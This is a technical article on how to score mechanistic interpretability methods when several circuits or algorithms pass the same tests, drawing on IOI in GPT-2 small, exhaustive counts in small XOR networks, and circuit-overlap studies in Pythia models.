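# Scoring interpretability methods when several explanations are correct

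## What interpretability benchmarks score, and how several answers can be right

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until a network's outputs are good, so nobody writes the procedure the network follows, and researchers have to recover it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks this work into three steps: split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposals. Many methods now automate some of this work. An interpretability benchmark compares them by running each one on a fixed set of networks and tasks and scoring what it returns.

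Scoring an interpretability method is fairly straightforward if each behaviour has one correct explanation. But several recent studies report behaviours with many explanations that all pass the field's usual tests, even though some share almost no parts. A benchmark can then mark correct answers wrong if it allows only one, or reward mistakes if it accepts every explanation that passes.

### What a method returns

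The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) using GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

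GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

An explanation of how the model gets to "Mary" can take several forms. The most common is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found one with 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some of these heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. A method may instead return features, which are patterns of activation that each stand for something, such as "this name has appeared before". Or it may return an algorithm, together with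 a map from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. For IOI, the algorithm could list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats this pair as the full form of an explanation, with the algorithm as the "what" and the map as the "where".

Some methods return only written descriptions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent run experiments on individual components and describe what each one does, then compared its descriptions with those of human experts.

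These forms make different claims, and even a single form can make more than one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a feature connected with sentiment, which may predict a text's sentiment, let a researcher steer it, or carry the model's own decision about it. Each of these claims needs its own test, so a benchmark has to specify which one it scores. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has one track for circuits and a separate track for variables mapped onto activations.

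### Ablation, faithfulness and interchange

Researchers test explanations by interfering with the network while it runs. In an ablation, they replace a component's activation and look at what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on another input.

The choice of replacement value matters. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, which they thought might be because later components rely on the usual average. They instead used the component's average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserves whatever is constant across such sentences and removes the information about who is who. Activation patching, which takes the value from another input, needs three runs (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). One run uses the original prompt, and another uses an altered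 prompt that lacks the relevant clue. In the third, the researcher swaps a component's activation between the two and lets the rest of the network proceed. The altered prompt partly determines what the researcher is studying. Mueller and colleagues point out that if one of the names is replaced with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than simply producing the right name.

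Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For IOI, Wang and colleagues measured behaviour by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 in the full model. Ablating the attention heads outside the circuit changed this average by 0.46, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Other studies use different formulas for faithfulness.

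An interchange intervention also copies an activation from one input to another, but its purpose is to test an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that a certain activation in GPT-2 small holds the repeated name. To test this, we run the model on the prompt above, where the repeated name is John, and on a second prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the repeated name is Mary. We then copy the activation from the second run into the first. The algorithm now crosses out Mary, leaving John. If the network also outputs "John", the two agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

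### The acceptable set

None of these tests singles out one explanation by design. Each has a pass mark, explicit or not, and whatever clears the mark passes. Write $T$ for a test and $e$ for the error it tolerates. The acceptable set is the set of all explanations $x$ that pass test $T$ within tolerance $e$:

$$A(T, e) = \{\, x : \mathrm{error}_T(x) \le e \,\}$$

$T$ includes everything the tester chose: the inputs, the kind of ablation, the measure of behaviour, and the kinds of explanation considered. Changing any of these, or the tolerance, can change the acceptable set. The 26-head circuit differs from the full model by 13%, so it belongs to the set at a tolerance of 15% but not at 10%. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven groups, and its faithfulness was comparable, so the set can contain more than one circuit.

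The set can harmlessly have several members if they all amount to the same explanation. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. When incompatible explanations pass the same test, the result is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a method should then report the whole class of equally good explanations, because choosing one would be arbitrary.

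The four-component network is an example small enough to work through by hand. Its components are a, b, c and d, and a component "works" unless someone has ablated it. The network's output is right when c works and at least one of a and b works, and d has no effect. In IOI terms, a and b might be two heads that can each copy the name, and c a head that both of them depend on.

Four components have 16 subsets, counting the empty one. Testing a subset means ablating every component outside it and checking the output. Six subsets are sufficient, meaning the output stays correct. How many of these count as correct explanations depends on the test's other criteria.

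| What the test demands | Subsets that pass |
|---|---|
| The output is right with everything else ablated | {a,c}, {b,c}, {a,b,c}, {a,c,d}, {b,c,d}, {a,b,c,d} |
| The same, and removing any member breaks it | {a,c}, {b,c} |
| The subset matches the full network under every further ablation of its members, and has no idle member | {a,b,c} |

The middle row holds the minimal sufficient sets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the general rule that the smallest faithful circuit needs every connection into an AND gate but only one connection into each OR gate, and any one will do. In the four-component network, the AND gate makes c necessary, while the OR gate needs only a or b, and the test does not distinguish between those two choices.

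The bottom row adapts a stricter criterion from Wang and colleagues called completeness: a circuit should still behave like the full model when the same components are knocked out of both. {a,c} fails this because knocking out a stops the circuit from working, while the full network still works through b. So the four-component network has two right answers if the question is which components are just enough, and one if the question is which components the network can use. Neither question seems obviously better to me, and a benchmark has to specify which one it is based on.

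A simple search also fails on the four-component network. Ablating one component at a time makes only c appear to matter, because a and b can each substitute for the other, yet {c} alone is not sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes this blind spot for components joined by OR, and notes that restoring single components in a corrupted run does find them. That also fails here, because restoring a has no effect while c is still corrupted.

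### Why many answers pass

When a benchmark collects explanations from several methods, or from several runs of one method, many different explanations may pass. This can happen for four distinct reasons.

The model may contain redundant routes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads contribute little until the name mover heads are knocked out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that redundancy goes further, with several circuits for one task active at the same time in normal operation. Either way, {a,c} and {b,c} are both correct answers to the question of what suffices.

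Explanations may also describe the model at different levels of abstraction. For IOI, the three-step algorithm, the description by seven groups of heads and the full list of 26 heads can all be right. Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations do not conflict, and they hold the level fixed in their experiments so that any disagreement they find is real. Explanations in words are harder to score because, as Haklay and colleagues note, equally valid answers may differ in framing as well as in abstraction.

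A third possibility is that the test is too weak to reject wrong answers. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) set no limit on the complexity of the map between algorithm and activations, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on IOI with randomly initialised language models. Those models had learned nothing, so there was no IOI algorithm in them to find. A less extreme weakness is that many circuit studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that the method never selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflates a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

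Alternatively, the method may be noisy. A discovery method typically estimates each component's importance from a sample of prompts and then applies a cut-off, so components near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) concludes that the circuit found depends on the whole estimation pipeline as well as the model. If the test also uses few prompts, a poor circuit can pass by chance.

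Several explanations can all be correct only when the model has redundant routes to the same result or when the explanations describe it at different levels. Weak tests and noisy methods also produce multiple explanations, but these reflect faults of measurement, and a benchmark that cannot distinguish them from real plurality will count errors as discoveries. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to tell the two apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits for a copying task and got different connections each time, but the circuits did the same job, which suggests that each run found one of several interchangeable answers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of circuit discovery on IOI within the range that published implementations use, and found that the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Those circuits were functionally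 uncorrelated, so interchangeable answers do not explain the differences between them.

Retesting each returned explanation on fresh prompts and under a stricter ablation catches some errors. If a method returns {a,c} and then {b,c}, it has found two right answers, whereas {a,d} fails once the other components are ablated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with randomised weights, to see how high it can score when there is no trained mechanism to find. It also helps to check that the tests can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different groups of components, and then showed that their pipeline detected the difference.

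### Five ways of scoring

Existing and proposed benchmarks score explanations in five main ways. The most direct is to compare a method's output with an answer key, which is the explanation or explanations that the benchmark treats as correct. This is possible when the benchmark's makers built or trained a known circuit into the network. Faithfulness and size scores give the most credit to circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour with the fewest parts. Agreement scores measure how similar the explanations are when the same method runs again or another analyst applies it. Usefulness scores measure how much an explanation helps someone do a further task, such as predicting or changing what the network does. Coverage scores measure what share of the acceptable explanations, or of their distinct classes, a method finds.

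## Small networks where every explanation can be counted

Researchers who find two good circuits in a language model can't tell how many more there are, because the model has too many subsets to test. In a very small network, they can test every subset. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections. These have $2^{18}$, or 262,144, subsets, and an ordinary computer can test them all.

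Méloux and colleagues trained networks at roughly this scale to compute logic gates, then listed every explanation that passed the field's tests perfectly. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. The main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, so a test can cover all of them, and no circuit can pass just because the test missed the inputs where it fails.

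### Two strategies and four searches

Méloux and colleagues sort interpretability research into two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then work out what it computes. In "what-then-where", they start from a candidate algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out. Each strategy involves two choices, so Méloux and colleagues ran four searches, one per choice, to test whether each had only one good answer.

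The search for circuits tested subsets of the network in isolation and kept those that still computed the gate correctly. In the XOR network, 85 circuits computed XOR without error.

The search for interpretations looked for the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could be computing. More than one gate can fit because a neuron outputs a number, and there are different ways to map numbers to true and false. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if outputs above 0.3 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 0.7. Counting high values as false instead turns these into NOR and NAND. The choice for one neuron also affects which gates fit the neurons after it, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies. The 85 XOR circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500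 in total.

The search for algorithms started with candidate algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", which needs the intermediate values "A or B" and "A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A", which needs "A without B" and "B without A" instead. Both formulas give the right output in all four cases, so outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Interchange interventions also test the intermediate values, but Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could still reach 100% accuracy on the same network.

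The last search fixed an algorithm and looked for all the places in the network that could hold its variables. If a neuron in a later layer copies an earlier one, for example, a researcher can swap the variable in either place with the same effect. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning perfect mappings that use no unnecessary neurons.

All four searches returned more than one answer. The results for algorithms and mappings are probably more troubling, because interchange interventions use the network's internals, and many researchers hoped this would distinguish between explanations that fit the outputs equally well.

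Some of these answers may not deserve to be called correct. A circuit can pass even if it includes an unnecessary connection, as {a,c,d} does in the four-component network, so some of the 85 circuits may be others with unnecessary connections added. Some of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit may also come from labeling values only true or false when the network uses finer distinctions. The neuron in the example above outputs 0.1 plus 0.4 for every input that is 1. This description fits all its values without a cut between true and false, while OR and AND each discard a distinction that later neurons may use.

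Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so. They discuss stricter criteria for someone who wants to understand the network, and point to a framework for validating each explanation with several complementary tests.

### What makes the count rise or fall

The count depends heavily on the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm-first strategy. Some of this increase comes from having more candidates. Going from three to four neurons in each of two hidden layers raises the number of connections from 18 to 28, and the number of subsets of those connections from 262,144 to about 268 million. With a thousand times as many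 candidates, more will pass even if a smaller share does.

The count fell when one network had to learn several gates at once, probably because the network had less spare capacity. A connection that is idle for one gate may be needed for another. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, reports that wider hidden layers significantly increase the number of equivalent circuits and that task complexity is a strong predictor of that number. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits rose. A long list of circuits can therefore describe a single route through the network. A benchmark might do better to count distinct classes of circuit than individual circuits.

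These results are hard to extrapolate to language models. A language model is far wider than any of these networks, which suggests more circuits per behaviour, but it also has to learn an enormous number of tasks with the same components, which suggests fewer. The small-network results don't show which effect is larger.

Having several explanations is not unique to logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits when they searched part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

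Keeping only the sparsest circuit did not leave a single answer in the small networks. Sparsity is a count of parts, and several circuits can tie for the lowest count, just as {a,c} and {b,c} tie at two components in the four-component network. Breaking the tie requires another criterion. Even when one circuit is the sparsest, a researcher still has to choose among its interpretations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* tried training networks to be sparse with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and orthogonalisation, which pushes a layer's weights to point in different directions. Both were only weakly correlated with having a unique circuit.

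### Why different circuits can add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues object that the networks in this work are too simple to reveal much about circuits in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They argue on theoretical grounds that transformers, too, should have many circuits per task. Their argument relies on a transformer's computation being largely a sum. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes its final scores. In the proof, each of these additions is an edge, and a circuit is a set of edges that remain while the rest contribute zero.

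The argument first assumes that the edges' effects on the final scores simply add up. If $C$ is a circuit and $x$ a prompt, the circuit's scores are

$$z_C(x) \approx z_0(x) + \sum_{k \in C} J_k(x)$$

where $z_0(x)$ is a baseline that is the same for every circuit and $J_k(x)$ is the contribution of edge $k$. Finding two circuits that behave alike then means finding two sets of edges whose contributions have nearly the same sum. This can easily happen by coincidence. If five edges add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the gap between "Mary" and "John", then the first edge alone, the second with the fifth, and the third with the fourth all add 5, and these three circuits have no edge in common.

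With enough edges, such coincidences become unavoidable. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of exactly $s$ edges. Suppose that no edge adds or subtracts more than $B$ from any score. Every sum then lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Round each sum to the nearest multiple of a small number $\delta$, and let $D$ be the number of scores the test looks at, counting every prompt. The number of different rounded results is at most

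$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more circuits than possible rounded results, at least two circuits must have the same rounded result. Each summed contribution then differs by at most $\delta$ between such circuits.

Two circuits that share a result might still be almost identical, so the proof needs another count. Two circuits of $s$ edges with $t$ edges in common have an overlap of $t/(2s-t)$. Let $V$ be an upper limit on how many circuits overlap with a given circuit by more than some threshold. If

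$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V$$

then some rounded result holds so many circuits that they cannot all be close relatives, and at least one pair has an overlap below the threshold.

The last step explains why small differences in the scores do not change the answers. Suppose "Mary" leads every other word by at least 3 in the full model. If pruning the model to a circuit moves every score by less than 1.5, "Mary" still comes first. In general, a shift smaller than half the lead cannot change the model's top choice, so a test of accuracy alone gives both circuits full marks.

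The argument explains well why several correct explanations are unsurprising, but it proves less than it may seem to. The pigeonhole step shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could still disagree with the full model. Their faithfulness follows from a separate assumption that pruning shifts every score by less than half the lead. The theorem also assumes a matching pair of circuits with low overlap, and the counting only gives conditions under which such a pair exists.

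Those conditions are hard to meet, because $K$ grows exponentially with the number of scores. In the proof, each attention head and each MLP block counts as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. Even if every score could take only ten rounded values, 46 scores would be enough to break the guarantee. The experiments by Chen and colleagues use a finer graph with about 32,500 connections. If the same approximation held there, circuits of 1,000 connections would keep the guarantee for up to about 1,900 scores, before allowing for low overlap. The argument is therefore strongest for narrow tests, such as one that only measures the gap between two names, for which 1,900 scores is plenty. GPT-2 produces a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, so a test that compared all of them would exceed the limit on a single prompt.

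The theorem also leaves out normalisation layers, which rescale the running total and so break the simple sum, and it treats the effect of each edge as linear. A linear approximation is most reliable for small changes, but keeping only a sparse circuit removes most of the model. The theorem does not show how many circuits GPT-2 small has for IOI. Chen and colleagues' experiments on pretrained models are better evidence on that question.

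In the example with five edges, the second and fifth edges form a circuit only because 4 and 1 happen to add up to 5. A benchmark that tests only for sufficiency has to accept this circuit, even though it leaves out three edges that contribute in the full model.

### When any algorithm fits

Interchange interventions also have a weakness, which Sutter and colleagues turned into a theorem. To swap a variable, researchers must first specify where it is in the activations. A single neuron rarely holds a variable, so they use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinate that supposedly holds the variable, translate back, and run the rest of the network. Most studies allow only linear maps, which roughly means rotating the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not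 require that restriction.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, a network that solves a task can match almost any algorithm for that task perfectly. Their proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Assume that different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer. The activations then identify the input, even if the network makes no use of most of that information.
2. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work out which input the network received, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and put this value in a coordinate of its own. It stores the information it will need later in a coordinate that the algorithm does not use.
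3. After a swap, the map has to translate the altered coordinates back into activations. It picks activations that lead the rest of the network to the output the algorithm predicts. These exist as long as each layer has activations that can produce every possible output.
4. The same construction works at the next layer, and so on up to the output.

The map performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only records the input and provides a way to produce outputs. The remaining assumptions are mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable a place.

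The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps of increasing complexity. One of their tasks is to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the fit between a small trained network and two plausible algorithms got much worse in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network carries out the computation. But with non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. For untrained networks, the fit reached more than 80% on the same task.

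The same exercise for IOI used Pythia, a family of language models that comes in many sizes. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, yet the maps aligned them with an algorithm for it. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes a network that solves the task.

However, an algorithm that remembers the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. More importantly, a map trained on IOI prompts with one set of names had low accuracy on prompts with other names. The map had learned facts about particular names, and a benchmark could detect this by always testing on new names.

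Restricting the maps also helps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that linear maps are the better instrument, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Some networks may well store information non-linearly, in which case a linear map would miss a correct explanation. The class of permitted maps is therefore part of the test $T$ that defines a benchmark's acceptable set. If $T$ permits every map, the set contains almost every algorithm, and we learn nothing about the network from finding an algorithm in it.

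### The cost of finding them all

A language model has too many possible circuits for a benchmark to find every valid one by checking each in turn. GPT-2 small has 32,500 connections, and the number of subsets of those connections has almost 9,800 digits. A clever algorithm might avoid checking them all, and *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether one could exist.

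They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a unit. In a typical problem, an algorithm receives a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that produces the same output as the network on that input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Keeping the network shallow does not remove the difficulty, and many of the hard problems are also hard to approximate. Some are harder still, including certain versions that require the circuit to match the network on every possible input.

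Counting circuits is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does. So the method that worked for XOR will not generally scale to large models, even with much faster computers.

These results describe the worst case. Trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to search, and existing methods often find circuits in language models. But those methods don't guarantee that they have found the smallest circuit or all of the circuits. If a method returns three circuits for a behaviour and then stops finding new ones, there could be only three or many more that it cannot reach.

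Adolfi and colleagues also looked for more modest questions that take little computation to answer. One is how to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and has at least one known breaking point (a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working) but may also contain neurons that do nothing. The four-component network shows why such a circuit is quick to find. The search starts with no components and adds d, a, c and b in that order, testing after each step. The output first becomes correct when c is added, so {a,c,d} is sufficient and c is a breaking point, although d does nothing. The full network works by definition, so this search always succeeds, and it never needs more tests than there are components.

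The search's result depends on the order in which it adds components. The order c, a, b, d gives {a,c}, with a as the breaking point, while c, b, a, d gives {b,c}, with b as the breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues call the components that all minimal sufficient circuits share a necessary circuit, and removing it breaks every sufficient circuit in the network. In the four-component network, the necessary circuit is c alone.

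## Several faithful circuits in one pretrained language model

A researcher who has found one circuit in a pretrained language model can't list all the others, but can search for one that differs from it as much as possible. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of search on GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead reran one discovery method on different samples of words, and Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, worked with groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. All three studies found several circuits that passed their tests. For a benchmark, it matters whether this happens because the models have redundant routes or because the tests are easy to pass.

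### Searching for circuits that share few edges

Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, a method that learns which of a model's edges to keep. An edge carries one component's output to a later component. Each edge $k$ has an adjustable score, which sets the probability $p_k$ that the method keeps it. At each training step, the method draws a set of edges with these probabilities, sets the signal along every other edge to zero, and runs the model on the task. It then adjusts the scores to reduce a loss with four terms, where each $\lambda$ is a weight:

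$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The fidelity term is small when the kept edges alone produce the right name. The sparsity term is the average of $p_k$ over all edges, which favours small circuits. The completeness term is small when the discarded edges cannot do the task without the circuit. (This differs from the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.) The overlap term is the new one. If $R$ is the set of edges in the circuits found so far and $E$ is the number of edges in the model, then

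$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{k \in R} p_k$$

The objective now penalizes an edge from an earlier circuit more than an unused one, so the search reuses an edge only if it improves the other three terms enough to offset the extra penalty.

On IOI, this search found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, which is about twice the 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share. The results were similar on eight other tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". On these tasks, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

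Even without the penalty, two IOI runs from different random starting points overlapped by only 18.5%, so most edges differ between ordinary reruns. But someone who made only two ordinary runs would still underestimate how different two passing circuits can be.

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and together used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. This number is less informative than it looks, because it falls quickly when the search is noisy. If each run independently had a 90% chance of including a necessary edge, only about 12% of the necessary edges would appear in all 20 runs.

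### A stricter target makes the circuits more alike

The IOI test used here compares only two names. A circuit passes if it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks thousands of irrelevant words above both. To show how much this matters, Chen and colleagues ran a control with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. They ran it once with its normal target, which is to match the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, and once with an easier target that covered only the task.

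| Task | Target | Lowest overlap between runs | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | Full output distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Right answer only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | Full output distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

In the docstring task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.064 means they share 12% of their edges, and 0.340 means they share 51%. The increase in circuit size doesn't explain the change on IOI, because random circuits of the larger size would overlap by less than 1%.

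Chen and colleagues read this as a warning about apparent stability. They think the harder target makes the method keep edges that support the model's general predictions but have little to do with the task, and that these shared edges make the runs look alike. That may well be part of the reason, but their own counting argument also suggests that coincidental matches between circuits become much rarer when the test covers every score instead of one gap between two names. If so, some of the different circuits found under the easier target get the right name without reproducing much of what the model does.

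The control changes what the method searches for, so it doesn't directly measure how many of the easier circuits would fail a stricter test. The result still matters for any benchmark that credits a method for finding several circuits. A method could find more "different" circuits simply because the benchmark checks less of the output. Even with the stricter target, about half of each IOI circuit is unshared in the least similar pair, so a lax test doesn't fully explain the differences between circuits.

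### Three edges that almost solve the task

Even if most edges vary, all the circuits might contain a small essential core. Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges, which together are over 90% accurate on their own, for the smallest subset that still works. They found a subset of three edges. The first carries the input to the MLP block in layer 0, the second takes that block's output to head 7 in layer 10, and the third takes the head's output to the final scores. With every other edge set to zero, this circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time.

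It probably does so much more crudely than the full model. An attention head's queries and keys determine which words it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. The second edge feeds only the head's values, so the head's attention can no longer depend on the words in the prompt. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a "negative name mover", which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. If it attends to all the words about equally, it will lower John's score twice and Mary's once, which leaves Mary ahead. The circuit would then be counting names, and the IOI test can't detect this because the right name is always the one that occurs once.

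No single edge of this core is necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%, and removing all three lowered it no further. The edges form a chain, so removing one stops anything from passing along the whole chain. Since accuracy stays high when this happens, the full model can do without the chain. But removing a second edge does lower accuracy, so the edges must also interact with the rest of the network.

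There is weaker evidence that a circuit can do without the core altogether. When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found accurate circuits only after splitting the prompts by word order and searching on each half separately. In one half, the right name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other half, it comes second. Each half is an easier task than IOI. A circuit can get every prompt in the first half right by always copying the first name, without detecting which name occurs twice. These circuits therefore don't show that a circuit can perform IOI itself without the core.

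### Different edges that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew three independent samples of words from each of four frequency bands and from a control condition that mixed the bands. They found circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps an edge only if removing it changes the full output distribution by more than a threshold. They obtained 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

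Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap between 0.366 and 0.763, depending on the model. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385 to 0.795. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appears even when the word frequencies are the same, so it is not evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the differences between the circuits affected function. They took the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges that only one band's circuit contained, and tested the result on every band. In the largest model, these extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so edges that look specific to rare words evidently help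 with common words too. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

They also copied activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, and copying within a band worked no better. This is good evidence that the internal representations are interchangeable, and it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC selected.

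The shared edges show a similar pattern to the 11 edges in GPT-2 small. Edges present in all five conditions recover 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in the largest. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share a common core, but a strict intersection misses most of it in the largest model. A benchmark that compares several runs would be more informative if it used a majority vote.

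In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer words to common ones (92% accuracy) than from common words to rarer ones (72%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. In a second task, where the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, but circuits still transferred broadly between bands.

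### Whole components hide the differences

These comparisons only work if the test keeps exactly the edges that the method selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions in the largest model. Accuracy was about 12% with those edges alone and about 97% with every outgoing connection of the same components, which is the 85-point increase mentioned earlier. A benchmark that scores whole components would give this incomplete circuit an almost perfect score.

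Comparing circuits by whole components also makes different circuits look alike, so high agreement can mean that the units are too coarse to tell mechanisms apart. The two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small have a 4.1% overlap in edges but a 64% overlap in components, mainly because each includes over two thirds of all the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components recur from example to example but are hardly specific to a task. Ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance about as much as ablating the circuit for an unrelated task. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

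### When different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their pipeline on the two-rule transformers mentioned earlier to check that it doesn't always report interchangeable circuits. They trained ten of these transformers, using a cue at the start of each prompt to select whether to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the networks learned both rules. In six of those seven, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLP blocks.

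In those six networks, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211. More importantly, the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The pipeline can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least when the difference is this large. Two rules that share more of their components in a pretrained model could be harder to separate.

Pretrained models appear to contain such differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task and finds that each circuit was faithful on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Mahale's IOI circuits also differed in what they did. Circuits that are interchangeable on a copying task may therefore not be interchangeable on other tasks, so a benchmark would have to test transfer for each task it includes.

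### Every subset of twelve neurons

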